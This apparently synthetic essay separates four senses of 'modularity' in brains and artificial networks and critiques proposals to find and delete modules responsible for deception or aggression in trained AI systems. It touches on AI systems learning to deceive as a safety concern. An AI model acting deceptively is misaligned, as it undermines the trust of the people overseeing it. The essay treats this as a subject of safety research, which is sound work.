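# Four senses of modularity in arguments from brains to AI systems

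## What are the four things meant by calling a brain modular?

Modularity is the property of having parts that one can tell apart and handle separately. Engineers use the word for software and machines. Psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers have applied it widely to minds and brains since the philosopher Jerry Fodor published *The Modularity of Mind* in 1983, and people now use it when discussing artificial intelligence too. Most current AI systems are artificial neural networks, which are very large collections of simple units joined by adjustable connections, or weights. A training process sets the weights without anyone deciding what each unit is for. It would help a great deal if such networks were decomposable, meaning that people could divide them into parts and understand, change or remove those parts largely one at a time. A brain is also a network that nobody designed,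 and scientists regularly describe it as modular, so brains look like evidence that AI networks could be decomposable.

How good the evidence is depends on what "modular" means, and there is little agreement about that. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, compare modularity to beauty in art, which everyone thinks is important and nobody can define. *Beyond modular and non-modular states* reports that decades of debate have produced no consensus on what a module is. Some of this disagreement is really about brains, but a good part of it comes from people using the same word for four different claims: that units of the same kind lie together in space, that units form densely connected groups, that damage can remove one function and leave another, and that a component works without access to information held elsewhere.

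The word has other uses that matter less here. Neurobiologists sometimes call any repeated unit of tissue, such as a column of cortex, a module. *Allocating structure to function* (Anderson and Finlay, 2014) also sets this usage aside. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes two more. In one reading of the linguist Noam Chomsky, a module is an innate body of knowledge about one subject, such as grammar. For many evolutionary psychologists, it is any mental system that natural selection shaped for a particular job. Neither is a claim about whether a network will separate into parts.

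### Units that lie together

A system is modular in the spatial sense if units of one kind or role lie together in distinct regions. Some authors call this anatomical modularity. A standard example is V5, also called MT, a patch of visual cortex that *Causal Modelling and Brain Connectivity in Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes as specifically involved in processing visual motion. To test for this kind of modularity, a researcher uses electrodes or a scanner to find out what each unit responds to, and records where each one sits. The researcher then checks whether units with the same role are closer together than they would be if the same roles were scattered at random across the tissue.

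The resulting map of responses does not show that the region is reserved for the role in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) defines a stricter notion, strong localization, which requires fairly circumscribed circuitry that serves one system alone. The fusiform face area, once the textbook example of a region for faces, also becomes active when people look at cars and birds, so it can pass the spatial test and fail the stricter one. The reverse can also happen, because the encyclopedia's definition allows the dedicated circuitry to lie in several separate places.

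### Units with dense connections among themselves

In the connectivity sense, a system is modular if its units form groups with many connections within each group and few between groups, regardless of where the units are. The usual brain example is the network of nerve fibers in the human brain. Researchers divide the brain into regions, estimate from diffusion MRI scans how many fibers run between each pair of regions, and look for groups in the resulting table. *The modular organization of human anatomical brain networks* (Betzel, Medaglia and colleagues, 2017) uses this method, and *Functional specialization, modularity and communication* (Puxeddu, Seguin and Sporns, 2024) cites evidence of such groups in a roundworm, the fruit fly and several mammals.

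The common score for this sense is Q, which the physicists Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced in 2004. It is the share of connections that fall inside groups minus the share one would expect there by chance. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, write it as a sum with one term for each group:

Q = Σ_c [ (L_c / L) − (d_c / 2L)² ]

The letter c labels a group, and Σ_c means "add up over all the groups". L is the number of connections in the whole network, and L_c is the number with both ends in group c. A unit's degree is the number of connections it has, and d_c is the sum of the degrees of all the units in group c. Every connection has two ends, so the network has 2L ends, and d_c/2L is the fraction of them that belong to group c. If every connection were cut in the middle and the loose ends were rejoined at random, the chance that a given connection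 would have both ends in group c would be about (d_c/2L)². By this measure, a group counts as a module when the actual share of connections inside it, L_c/L, exceeds that figure.

A small case shows the arithmetic. Take eight units in two groups of four. Inside each group every unit connects to every other, which makes six connections per group, and a single further connection, the bridge, runs from a unit in group 1 to a unit in group 2. So L is 13 and L_c is 6 for both groups. Each group has 13 connection ends: two for each of its six internal connections and one for its end of the bridge. That makes d_c/2L equal to 13/26, or one half, and

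Q = 2 × (6/13 − 1/4) ≈ 0.42.

The Q of 0.42 applies only to this division of the network. If all eight units are in one group, Q is zero. If each group instead has two units from each of the original groups, with the bridge running between the new groups, Q is about −0.19. When people quote "the Q of a network", they mean the highest value found by searching through many divisions.

This network's Q of 0.42 is close to the maximum for two groups of equal size, which is 0.5. With g such groups, Q cannot exceed 1 − 1/g, as Béna and Goodman note. For fifty groups the maximum is 0.98, so 0.42 would be unremarkable. Fortunato and Barthélemy mention a rule of thumb that values above 0.3 or 0.4 indicate real groups, but they also warn that a value has no meaning by itself, since random networks can score high by chance. A network's Q therefore needs to be compared with that of random networks of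 the same size.

Two studies of resting human brains show that Q can mislead when it isn't compared with values from random networks. *A Hybrid CPU-GPU Accelerated Framework for Fast Mapping* reports a mean Q of 0.81 for networks whose nodes are voxels, the tiny cubes into which a scanner divides the brain. *Revealing Topological Organization of Human Brain Functional Networks*, which used near-infrared light instead of a magnetic scanner, reports 0.28. Yet the second set of brain networks was further above chance, at about 15.6 standard deviations on average, compared with about 13.7 for the first.

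The smallest group that Q can pick out also depends on the size of the whole network, which is an awkward property in a definition of a part. Fortunato and Barthélemy consider a ring of 30 groups, each with five fully connected units and each joined to its neighbors by single connections. Anyone looking at a drawing of it would count 30 modules. That division scores 0.876, but merging neighboring groups in pairs scores 0.888, so a search for the highest Q returns 15 modules. Puxeddu and colleagues add that many quite different divisions of a large network tend to have nearly the same high score, and that the result also depends on how one defines "chance". Betzel and colleagues changed the baseline to allow for the brain's tendency to save on wiring, and found different modules from the standard method's. Q can still be useful, but "the brain's modules", in this sense, are partly a product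 of choices in the analysis.

### Why functional connectivity is not function

Both studies with the contrasting Q values inferred their networks from activity rather than from traced fibers. Neuroscientists distinguish structural from functional connectivity. Structural connectivity is the physical connections between parts of a brain or, in an artificial network, the weights between units. Functional connectivity is statistical association between the activity of two parts, most often measured as the correlation between their signals over time. Researchers report densely linked groups in either kind of network as "modules."

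"Functional connectivity" is an unfortunate name, because an association between the activity of two parts does not show what either part does, or even that they interact. *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling* notes that the term implies nothing about how the association arose. If we cut the bridge in the eight-unit network and feed both groups the same flickering signal, their activity will rise and fall together. Functional connectivity between them will be high, although no connection joins them and they may be doing quite different things with the signal.

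Physical wiring constrains functional connectivity in the brain but does not determine it. *On nodes and modes in resting state fMRI* explains that if one region influences a second, and the second influences a third, the activity of all three becomes associated. Functional connectivity then links the first and third, although neither acts directly on the other. In macaques, according to the review *Monkey in the middle*, areas with no direct connection show functional connectivity because they share inputs and outputs. The corpus callosum, the main connection between the two halves of the human brain, allows a stronger test because some people are born without it, but the results are mixed. *Dynamic Interhemispheric Desynchronization in Marmosets and Humans* compared ten people who had a missing or underdeveloped callosum with healthy controls and found no difference in the strength of functional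 connectivity between matching areas on the two sides. *Functional Integration Between the Two Brain Hemispheres* reviews several studies that did find a loss, including one of 22 epilepsy patients whose callosum surgeons had cut.

How closely structural and functional connectivity agree depends even on the choice of statistic. Liu, Luppi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking methods for mapping functional connectivity in the brain*, computed functional connectivity in 239 ways for the same 326 healthy young adults. The resulting networks differed in how much block-like structure they showed, if any, and structural connectivity accounted for between none and a quarter of the variation in them. Functional connectivity is a statistical construct, not a physical thing, so there is no ground truth for deciding which of the 239 is right.

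The phrase "functional modularity" is ambiguous too. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, trained small artificial networks and reported that functional differentiation (a pattern in the correlations between units) appeared earlier in training than structural modularity (a pattern in the weights). Béna and Goodman instead use "functional modularity" to mean the ability of a part of a network to do a subtask independently. A reader comparing the two papers could easily think that they measured the same property.

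### Functions that damage can separate

In the functional sense, a system is modular if damage can impair one function and spare another, and different damage can do the reverse. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. Bergeron's *Functional independence and cognitive architecture* gives the example of one patient who can no longer recognize faces but still recognizes objects, and another who has the opposite impairment. The corresponding experiment in an artificial network is ablation, in which researchers disable or overwrite chosen units and see which abilities suffer. There is an old dispute about what one may infer about hidden parts from such patterns, but a system that shows the pattern is modular in the functional sense however that dispute is settled.

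Two functions can be doubly dissociated even if they share some machinery. As Bergeron points out, recognizing a face and recognizing an object evidently share the early stages of vision, and it is enough that each relies on at least one thing the other does not need. The functions don't need their own units either. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, call double dissociation the gold standard for modularity and complain that researchers mostly settle for a proxy, selectivity, which is the tendency of a single neuron or voxel to respond more to one function than to another. A network can show double dissociation even if its individual units are not selective.

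Two units are enough to show how tasks can share units and still be separable. Suppose the units have activities a and b, and one task reads off the sum a + b while another reads off the difference a − b. Both units serve both tasks, so neither is selective, and silencing either one disrupts both tasks. But erasing only the sum knocks out the first task and spares the second, and erasing only the difference does the opposite. The sum and the difference are each a subspace, a set of directions in a network's activity (here just one direction), and each direction may be spread over many units. Saha and colleagues therefore test for separation at three levels: between sets of units, between subspaces revealed by rotating the axes, and between subspaces that need not be at right angles to one another. In one kind of recurrent network (a network that feeds its own activity back into itself), they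 found a clear double dissociation between subspaces but none between sets of units. Deleting a block of units to remove one function may therefore damage others as well.

In a closely related sense, two processes are modular if they are separately modifiable, meaning that each can change without the other changing. Bergeron takes this idea from the psychologist Saul Sternberg, who looked for pairs of experimental factors such that altering the first affects only process A and altering the second affects only process B. Sternberg calls such processes modules. This test does not require brain damage, so the evidence can come from healthy people.

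### Components that cannot draw on outside information

In the encapsulation sense, a component is modular if it can use only its inputs and its own store of information while it works. The classic example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. The lines still look unequal to a viewer who has measured them, so knowing that they are equal does not affect whatever part of the visual system estimates length. A test for encapsulation is therefore to hold a component's inputs fixed, change the information in the rest of the system, and check whether the component's output changes. The test needs a strict definition of an input. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, every component would pass if anything it looked up while working counted as an input.

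This sense comes from Fodor, though encapsulation was only one of nine features on his list. A mental module has a narrow subject matter (domain specificity), runs whether or not the person wants it to, and has intermediate steps that are inaccessible to consciousness. It is fast, informationally encapsulated, and gives "shallow" outputs, which may include the concept of a dog but not that of a proton. It also has a fixed neural architecture, breaks down in characteristic ways, and develops at a characteristic pace and in a characteristic order. A system counts as modular if it has most of these features to an interesting extent, so modularity comes in degrees.

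Fodor nonetheless treated encapsulation as more or less essential, and it helps explain several of the other features. A system with little to consult can finish quickly. It will run regardless of what a person wants if it cannot consult those wants, and its outputs will be shallow if it has little information to build them from. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science puts domain specificity beside encapsulation at the center of the theory, and people confuse the two. Domain specificity limits what a component can take in, while encapsulation limits what it can use once it has started. A face recognizer that accepted only faces but consulted its owner's diary to work out who was likely to be at the door would be domain specific but not encapsulated.

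Fodor's list may be one source of the confusion over the word, because several of its items sound like the other senses. Characteristic breakdowns are close to the functional sense, and a fixed neural architecture is easy to read as the spatial one. Fodor expected the features to occur together because, if information can flow only along certain paths, the brain's layout will probably reflect that. But this is a conjecture about brains, and the definition does not guarantee it. According to *From Action to Cognition*, Fodor argued mainly for functional and not anatomical modularity, and never held that a module must sit in one bounded area.

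Later theorists loosened the concept, and the philosopher Peter Carruthers did so most thoroughly. Fodor had confined modules largely to perception and language, and excluded reasoning. In a 2006 book, Carruthers argued that the whole mind is modular, including reasoning, but acknowledged that this would not be remotely plausible if "module" meant what Fodor meant. He therefore dropped speed, shallow outputs, innateness and encapsulation from the definition. By the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's count, at most five of Fodor's nine features survived, and Carruthers later gave up three of those. A module was then a system that damage can impair separately and whose inner workings the rest of the mind cannot inspect. Bergeron quotes the weakest sense of "module" from the same book, which is just "a dissociable functional component" and so matches the functional sense.

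Carruthers keeps the word "encapsulation" but openly gives it a weaker meaning. In Fodor's sense, an encapsulated system can use no outside information while it works. In the weaker, "wide-scope" sense, there only has to be some outside information the system cannot use, so a system could qualify while consulting nearly everything. Findings that support modules in Carruthers's 2006 sense therefore do not show that any system is encapsulated in Fodor's 1983 sense.

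Network neuroscientists have broadened the word in a different way. Puxeddu and colleagues say that their modules are mathematical objects, far from Fodor's, and that these groups can share connections and functions with other groups. *Modularity in network neuroscience and neural reuse* (Stanley and De Brigard, 2016) goes further and describes the same kind of algorithm as a way of finding specialized subsystems whose parts cooperate. Calling a subsystem specialized is a claim about its function, which a count of connections cannot support alone.

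### The eight-unit network again

The network of two groups and a bridge shows how the senses differ, because its other properties can change while its wiring, and therefore its Q of 0.42, stays the same.

Suppose that the units of group 1 sit on the left half of a table and those of group 2 on the right. If we treat a unit's group as its kind, the network is modular in both the spatial and the connectivity sense. If we then shuffle the units so that each half holds two from each group, but keep the same connections, the network is no longer modular in the spatial sense. Q is unchanged because its formula doesn't include position. In a brain, the shuffle would require longer fibers, which take up more room and energy, so there is some reason to expect the two senses to occur together there. In most artificial networks, a unit's place in its layer is only an index number, so shuffling the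 units takes no extra room or energy.

Next, we can give the network two tasks, naming the object in a picture and saying whether the object would fit in a shoebox. Group 1 works out the object's shape for both tasks, and group 2 turns the shape into an answer by a computation that both tasks share. Q is still 0.42, but disabling either group prevents the network from completing either task, so no double dissociation between the tasks is possible. Looking for subspaces will not reveal one either, because the tasks share the computation itself and not only the units.

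The toy network still has two parts, a first stage and a second stage, which are functionally independent in Bergeron's sense. A system is functionally independent of another, with respect to some operation, if it performs the operation and could still do so with the other system idle, provided the information it needs arrived by some other route. For example, Broca's area may put speech sounds in order but depend on the superior temporal sulcus to supply them. Damage to the superior temporal sulcus then disrupts Broca's area's contribution to speech without destroying its ability to put things in order. This kind of independence helps someone understand the network one piece at a time, but it doesn't let them remove the shoebox task and keep the naming.

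Now suppose group 1 classifies a light as bright or dim, and group 2 classifies a tone as high or low. The bridge carries a signal from group 1 that biases group 2's output toward "high" when the light is bright, which makes a difference only for tones near the middle. Disabling group 1 leaves the network able to classify tones but not lights, and disabling group 2 does the reverse. This is a clean double dissociation, and Q is still 0.42. But group 2 is not encapsulated, because information from group 1 reaches it while it is processing the tone. The same middling tone is classified differently in a bright room than in a dim one. Group 2 would still pass the wide-scope test, since the bridge delivers only one of the things that group 1 has computed. Passing that test therefore doesn't assure an engineer that nothing learned in one part of a system can influence another part.

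| Sense | What someone claims | How to measure it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Units of one kind or role lie together in distinct regions | Map the role and position of each unit, and compare with random placement | Whether the region has dense connections inside it, and whether it also does other things |
| Connectivity | Units fall into groups with many connections inside each group and few between groups | Compute Q from the structural connections, and compare with random networks | Where the units lie, and what job, if any, each group does |
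| Functional | Damage can impair function A and spare B, and other damage can do the reverse | Look for a double dissociation, after lesions in brains or ablation in artificial networks | Whether the functions share parts, whether each has its own units, and what information passes between them |
| Encapsulation | A component can use only its inputs and its own store of information while it works | Hold the inputs fixed, change the information held elsewhere, and check the output | Where the component lies, how dense its connections are, and whether other parts would fail without it |

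## How have brains been cited as evidence that AI systems will come apart into parts?

In 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo published *Emergent modularity and safety*, a short post on the AI Alignment Forum. Ngo wanted a way to remove dangerous tendencies from a network after training. If a tendency such as deception were confined to one module, engineers could find that module and set its weights to zero, which Ngo calls module pruning. Much of the reason to hope that such modules exist comes from brains.

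### From a map of skills to a plan for deleting them

Ngo starts from the idea that brains and artificial networks are similar enough for knowledge of one to be a good starting point for reasoning about the other. An earlier version of the post opened with a stronger claim, that we should expect to understand large artificial networks in roughly the ways we understand brains unless we have specific reasons to think otherwise. One reader objected that nobody has direct access to all the parameters of a brain. Another said that one could claim the same about houses, because the claim depended mostly on the exception for specific reasons. Ngo replied that brains should serve as a starting point to be adjusted, like a base rate in forecasting. Ngo still believed the stronger claim but replaced it with the weaker one, which was all the post needed.

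A base rate is useful only for forecasting the same kind of event. If neuroscientists mean one thing when they call brains "modular" and computer scientists mean another when they call networks "modular", then brains don't supply a base rate for networks. So we should check what the word means each time the post uses it.

Ngo introduces modularity as the fact that different parts of the brain carry out different functions. As evidence, he cites neuroscientists' mapping of skills such as language use, memory consolidation and emotional responses to specific brain regions. This is modularity in the spatial sense, meaning that neurons with the same role lie together. Ngo notes that knowing where a skill is located often explains little about how it works, but makes it much easier to study further.

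The post then defines modularity in AI systems without mentioning location. Ngo sets aside "architectural" modularity, where people build a system from several networks trained for different objectives, and concentrates on "emergent" modularity, which a single network develops in training. Emergent modularity requires that the weights give rise to a modular structure and that the modules correspond to particular functions. Ngo says that this definition is weaker than Fodor's and that the modules need not be encapsulated.

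Ngo expects that in practice the structure of connections will reveal these modules, "similar to how it's done for biological neurons," but grants that a module's neurons could in theory be scattered across the network with only tenuous links between them. Here the argument moves from the spatial sense of modularity to the connectivity sense. Neuroscientists do divide brains up by their connections, as Betzel and colleagues did, but neuroscientists learned which regions serve language or memory by recording which regions are active during a task and by studying what patients lose after damage. The success of those maps would support the connection method only if the groups it finds matched the regions on the maps, and Ngo gives no evidence that they do. The post does cite work by Filan and colleagues, who had reported densely connected groups in simple trained networks.

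Ngo acknowledges that a group of connections might not have a function, and calls the evidence mixed. Chris Olah and colleagues had found small circuits in artificial networks that do things a person can understand, and Ngo also finds the evidence from brain lesions compelling, to the extent that artificial networks resemble brains. But Olah's group had also found units that respond to several unrelated things, a property known as polysemanticity.

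The lesions and the polysemantic units are both somewhat less direct evidence on the question than the post suggests. A stroke or an injury kills neurons that lie near one another, and those neurons may or may not form a densely connected group. Lesions therefore link functions to places in the brain, but they don't show whether the groups that an algorithm finds in a table of connections have functions. Polysemantic units don't prove that functions are inseparable, since the tasks in the two-unit example above shared both units and could still be separated. They are still a serious problem for module pruning, because Ngo proposes to zero the weights of whole sets of neurons.

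Ngo proposes that if structural modules turn out to implement functional ones, researchers could look for the modules responsible for deception or the pursuit of goals and delete them. Ngo thinks this is more achievable than reading a network's individual thoughts, because crude measurements of activity may be enough to locate a module. Deleting a large piece of a network would also harm abilities that people want to keep, but Ngo suggests that further training might restore them without fully rebuilding the module.

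Ngo gives the example of language models, which learn to repeat offensive content because nobody can filter all of it out of a huge collection of internet text. If small clusters of neurons held most of this content, engineers could zero those clusters and continue training on a smaller, more trustworthy collection. Ngo expects the method to apply more straightforwardly to agents that learn aggression or deception by training alongside other agents. Ngo also considers teaching agents to misbehave in limited ways, so that the misbehavior ends up in a module that engineers can remove. Ngo calls this idea highly speculative and adds that we should be very uncertain whether advanced AI systems will have modules that correspond to the skills we care about.

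### The argument with each sense written in

Here is Ngo's reasoning as a list of premises, with the sense of "module" that each one needs.

1. In brains, neurons that serve the same skill lie together in particular regions. (Spatial sense.)
2. Damage to one part of a brain can take away one skill and spare another, and damage elsewhere can do the reverse. (Functional sense.)
3. Artificial networks are enough like brains that what holds for brains is a good first guess about them. (No sense of its own. It carries over whatever the premises about brains established.)
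4. A large trained network therefore probably has parts that serve particular functions. (Functional sense.)
5. If it has such parts, each will have many connections inside it and few to the rest of the network, so an analysis of the connections will find them. (Connectivity sense.)
6. If the groups found in this way are also the parts whose loss impairs particular functions, one of them may be responsible for an unwanted trait such as deception. (Connectivity sense in the condition, functional sense in the result.)
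7. Setting that group's weights to zero will remove the trait, and further training will restore anything else the network lost without bringing the trait back. (Functional sense, and the trait must also be separately modifiable.)
8. Engineers could therefore make a network safer by finding the right module and deleting it.

Ngo states the condition in premise 6 openly and never claims to have established it, so the argument isn't a simple fallacy. Its problem is the evidence for the earlier steps. The brain maps support a claim about where neurons lie, which no later step uses. Much of the argument depends on the claim that connections will reveal the parts, but the only support from brains for that claim is the remark that neuroscientists proceed in a similar way. In brains, wiring costs at least favor keeping heavily connected neurons close together. Most artificial networks have no such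 costs, so we should be slow to use brains as a first guess on this point.

The functional sense of modularity requires a double dissociation, which takes two interventions with opposite results. Module pruning requires only one. An engineer who wants to remove deception and keep everything else can do so even if no other deletion would spare deception and destroy arithmetic. Pruning doesn't require encapsulation either, as the earlier example of the light and the tone showed, so Ngo can disclaim encapsulation without weakening the argument.

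Pruning requires more in another respect, because the brain evidence in the post is about skills, such as using language or consolidating memories, while the things Ngo wants to delete include traits, such as aggression and deception. A trait may have no machinery of its own. To deceive someone, a system needs to model what they believe and predict how they will react to a sentence, and it needs the same abilities to explain something honestly. If deception is mostly a particular use of those abilities, no group of units will hold it, even in a network whose skills separate cleanly. A lesion that destroys a patient's ability to recognize faces is therefore weak evidence about whether deception can be pruned.

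### Why do organisms have organs when evolved networks are tangles?

A commenter on Ngo's post suggested dropping the opening about brains. The commenter said modularity seems to be a common property of large systems that "evolved" by local optimization, which include both organisms and trained networks. One could therefore look for a general cause of modularity and ask whether it acts on AI systems, instead of arguing from the resemblance between brains and networks.

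In an earlier post, *Evolution of Modularity*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth had asked why evolution has produced modular organisms when machine learning, including methods that imitate evolution, tends to produce systems that are not modular. In 2022 a team at the AI Safety Camp, with Wentworth as mentor, took up this question, hoping to find theorems about when any process of selection or training will produce modules. CallumMcDougall (2022) lists the team's posts, written with Avery and Lucius Bushnaq, in *Selection Theorems*.

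The project's opening post uses several senses of modularity in a few lines. It says that humans have hearts and livers instead of a single "heartliver", that they have distinct sections of the brain that seem to do different things, and that the cells in each part interact more with one another than with the cells of other parts. The first example is both spatial and functional, because an organ is a lump of tissue with a job, and so is the second. Only the third is about connectivity. The post then contrasts all this with networks evolved on a computer, which it describes as "uniformly interconnected messes", and this description is about connectivity alone.

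The team measured modularity with Q, normalized against the average score of randomly connected networks. They were unhappy with this measure because computing Q for an artificial network requires turning its weights into a graph, and no method of doing so seemed clearly right to them. Two strong connections can cancel each other out, for example, so that two heavily connected groups exchange almost nothing. A later post reports that two conversion methods appeared to give such different answers that one might find significant modularity where the other found none. The team wanted a measure based on information, but two parts that never communicate can still share a great deal of information if both preserve the input. Functional connectivity has the same problem.

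Both of the main explanations they examined rest on simulations that measure Q. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved tiny networks by repeatedly copying the better ones with random changes. The networks received input from a "retina" of eight pixels, four wide and two high, and had to report whether it showed one of certain patterns on the left and one on the right. With this goal fixed, the evolved networks were not modular. When the goal alternated every few rounds of copying between "left and right" and "left or right", Kashtan and Alon reported networks with one module for each side and a small final part that combined the answers. Only that final part had to change when the goal did. Biologists call this kind of alternation "modularly varying goals", and at the time it was the leading explanation for why organisms have modules.

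The AI Safety Camp team could not reproduce the result. Their networks were not modular under either fixed or alternating goals, whatever mutation rates, population sizes and selection strategies they tried. They had simplified Kashtan and Alon's procedure for choosing parents and left out a second experiment with logic circuits, so they described the replication as having "mostly" failed. One of their guesses was that repeating the same switch between goals favors networks fine-tuned for that switch. Those networks could outperform modular ones on it, and modular networks might do better only when the change is new to them. The team proposed drawing goals from a large set and never showing a network the same one twice.

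*The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) gives the other explanation, that modularity evolves because it saves wiring and that faster adaptation is a consequence. The researchers used nearly the same retina task but kept the goal fixed and penalized connections. The resulting networks split into a left and a right module, and when the goal changed once, they adapted faster than networks evolved without the penalty. The researchers' press page says that the result helps explain "the neural modules in our brains" and will help scientists evolve smarter AI. This is a large jump from networks with fewer than twenty units. The densely connected groups in the retina networks do have separate jobs, but the two halves of the task are independent until the last step, so any sparse solution would tend to keep them apart. Few of the things that a brain or a language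 model does can be divided so neatly.

A commenter on the team's survey of these theories noticed that "modularity" was being used to mean more than one thing. The commenter wrote that a body with 100,000 cells built to pump blood and another 100,000 built to digest food will surely do better than one with 200,000 cells that each do both. But the commenter called this specialization, which is about function, whereas modularity is about connectivity. Cells with the same job also lie together, but mainly for practical reasons. Digestive cells have to be near the food, and muscle cells have to line up so that their forces add.

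To separate the two ideas, the commenter imagined a body with teleportation. Heart cells and digestive cells could be scattered at random, because the lungs could send oxygen, and the gut sugar, directly to every cell. Every cell would still be specialized, but a diagram of the connections would not look modular. The commenter added that artificial networks have something like teleportation, since units in a fully connected layer incur no penalty for connecting to every unit in the previous layer. Such networks can still have specialized units, such as ones that detect curves in images.

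A survey author replied that specialization and modularity are closely connected, though not synonyms. What makes a cell a blood-pumping cell is ultimately how its atoms connect. Why should one cluster that pumps and a separate one that digests work better than a single cluster that does both? The author agreed that local physics is part of the answer, but said it can't be the whole answer because designs on a computer are sometimes modular too.

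The commenter then asked whether the project was about why each cell doesn't do both jobs or why cells with different jobs are not intermingled. The commenter thought these questions probably had different answers, specialization for the first and logistics for the second. "I am asking both!" the author replied, expecting the reasons to be much the same and one set of theorems to predict both. The author had also asked whether anyone had calculated Q for the brain. The commenter didn't know, and had assumed the project was about gross anatomy, such as the cerebellum and the cortex being in different places, looking different and doing different things. The author was thinking about those differences too.

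I think the commenter was right about the terms. The eight-unit network had already shown that Q can stay fixed while the units move and the jobs change, so explaining one property doesn't necessarily explain the others. The author's hypothesis of a shared cause could still be true, but testing it would require measuring specialization and connectivity separately in the same systems, and the project had no such figures for brains. The author was thinking of a network in which every neuron is a node, whereas the nodes in Betzel and colleagues' network of the human brain are whole regions. At least for brains, the author's claim that organisms are more modular than trained networks was therefore based on comparing a general impression of anatomy with a score. The commenter doubted that the gap was real even in informal terms, since some AI agents also have distinct parts, such as one network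 that chooses actions and another that predicts the world.

The teleportation point damages the argument from brains more. If brains have densely connected groups partly because long connections use more resources, that reason doesn't apply on a computer unless someone imposes a similar constraint. The team suggested doing this by giving each unit an artificial position and penalizing connections according to their length. Such a network might become modular, but that wouldn't be evidence about networks trained in the usual way, without the penalty.

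The team also imagined a safety application: finding the part of a weak AI system that holds its goals, freezing those weights, and letting the rest grow more capable. Asked whether this would work, they wrote "We highly doubt it", but they offered it as a story about why the research matters. Freezing has the opposite aim to Ngo's deletion, but both need a part that engineers can treat separately. A high Q would not be enough for freezing to work, because the rest of the system could learn to ignore the frozen part, or come to send it signals with a different meaning, even if very few connections joined the two.

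### Copying the brain's parts instead of finding them

A more recent review, Salatiello's *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), uses brains to argue for building AI systems out of modules. It surveys engineering, evolutionary biology, neuroscience and AI, and concludes that modularity is a fundamental principle of both natural and artificial intelligence. It notes that these fields have mostly studied modularity separately and associate it with different benefits, such as evolvability in biology and energy efficiency in neuroscience. Salatiello takes this as a sign of one principle at work in many places, but the fields could equally be studying different properties under one name.

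The opening definition uses the connectivity sense. The next sentence brings in function by adding that the modules of a "typical" modular system are specialized and largely autonomous. Salatiello then says that modules receive only the information relevant to their task and are therefore robust against irrelevant information, which is close to encapsulation. None of this follows from the definition, and the light-and-tone network met the definition without being encapsulated.

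A few pages later there is a formal definition with different content. A model f is modular if it can be written as

f(x) = φ(m₁(x), m₂(x), …, m_M(x))

where x is the input, each m is a module with its own parameters, and φ is a function that combines their outputs. As it stands, every network satisfies this condition. We can let M equal 1, call the entire network m₁, and have φ pass the output along unchanged. Salatiello adds that modular models typically have a routing function, which selects the modules to use for a given input, and an aggregation function, which merges their results. That describes real designs such as mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks. But it still says nothing about the density of connections or about what anyone could remove.

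Some of the review's examples fail its own first definition. Salatiello sorts AI modules into implicit ones, which nearly all networks have, emergent ones, which form in training, and architectural ones, which people design. The leading example of an implicit module is a layer. In a simple feedforward network, however, units in the same layer have no connections to one another, and every connection runs between layers. Take two layers of four units, with each unit in the first connected to each unit in the second. There are 16 connections, none of them inside a layer, and each layer has half of the connection ends. If we treat the layers as the groups,

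Q = 2 × (0 − 1/4) = −0.5.

Layers are about as poor a division as one could choose if modules are defined by dense internal connections. A layer performs its own step on the previous layer's output, so it can count as functionally independent in Bergeron's sense. That is a reasonable sense of "module", but it differs from the review's stated definition.

On brains, Salatiello distinguishes the levels more carefully. The review covers neurons, small repeated circuits in the cortex, cortical areas and large-scale networks, and says there is no consensus on which level best captures the principles of human intelligence. It notes that an area consists of adjacent neurons, while a functional network can include distant regions that tend to be active together. One influential map has 180 areas in each hemisphere, while influential divisions into functional networks have between 7 and 20. The review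 also includes a division of intelligence into 16 broad abilities, based on large collections of test scores. These abilities describe how performance varies among people, and they need not correspond to any part of a brain.

Yet the review supports its summary statement that brains are modular by citing Fodor's 1983 book, a 1962 paper on complex systems by the economist Herbert Simon, and a 2009 study of brain networks. Fodor's claim was mainly about encapsulation, and he thought that reasoning was not modular. Salatiello later asks whether AI systems would benefit from a dedicated reasoning module because, in the brain, language and thought appear to depend on distinct systems. Support for that proposal has to come from evidence of modularity in the functional sense, and Fodor's theory counts against it.

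Mixing the senses does less harm here than it would in Ngo's argument, because Salatiello mainly recommends copying the brain's functional modules into AI systems by design. Engineers who build a memory store and a language model as separate components know where one ends and the other begins, whatever brains are like. The review's example is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents in an external database before it answers. People can remove or replace the database without retraining the model. Engineers can take a design idea from the brain and then test whether it works. Salatiello reports that such systems make fewer false statements, but also that modular networks often fail to specialize when nobody knows the structure of the task in advance.

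Salatiello is also cautious about modules that form by themselves. He writes that when researchers group units by their connections or activity, the resulting modules' functions are very hard to understand. Other methods have found subnetworks for particular subtasks, but in one such study the network did not reuse them when the same rule came up in a new combination. Salatiello adds that current language models have no dedicated reasoning module, and that their reasoning appears to come from training that encourages them to write more text before they answer.

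## Do parts that sit close together form densely connected subnetworks?

In brains, most of a region's connections go to its neighbors, and regions that sit close together often form densely connected subnetworks. This is mainly because long nerve fibers take up space and use energy, but also because signals take longer to travel along them. Betzel and colleagues argue that evolution should therefore tend to remove long connections, either by moving the two regions closer together or by shifting their function to regions that are already close. The long connections that remain probably do something that short ones could not easily do.

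A preference for neighbors can produce a high Q, the score for densely connected groups, even in a network with no natural groups. Take 100 units in a ring, each connected to the nearest three on either side, which makes 300 connections. If we cut the ring into ten arcs of ten units, each arc has 24 connections inside it, so

Q = 240/300 − 10 × (1/10)² = 0.7.

That is a high score, but the boundaries between arcs are arbitrary. We could move every boundary along by one unit and still get 0.7. Comparing the ring with randomly wired networks would not reveal this, because units in those networks are no more likely to connect to their neighbors than to any other unit, so the networks would score lower. When a brain's wiring diagram has a high Q, some of the score may just reflect short connections.

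### A baseline that allows for distance

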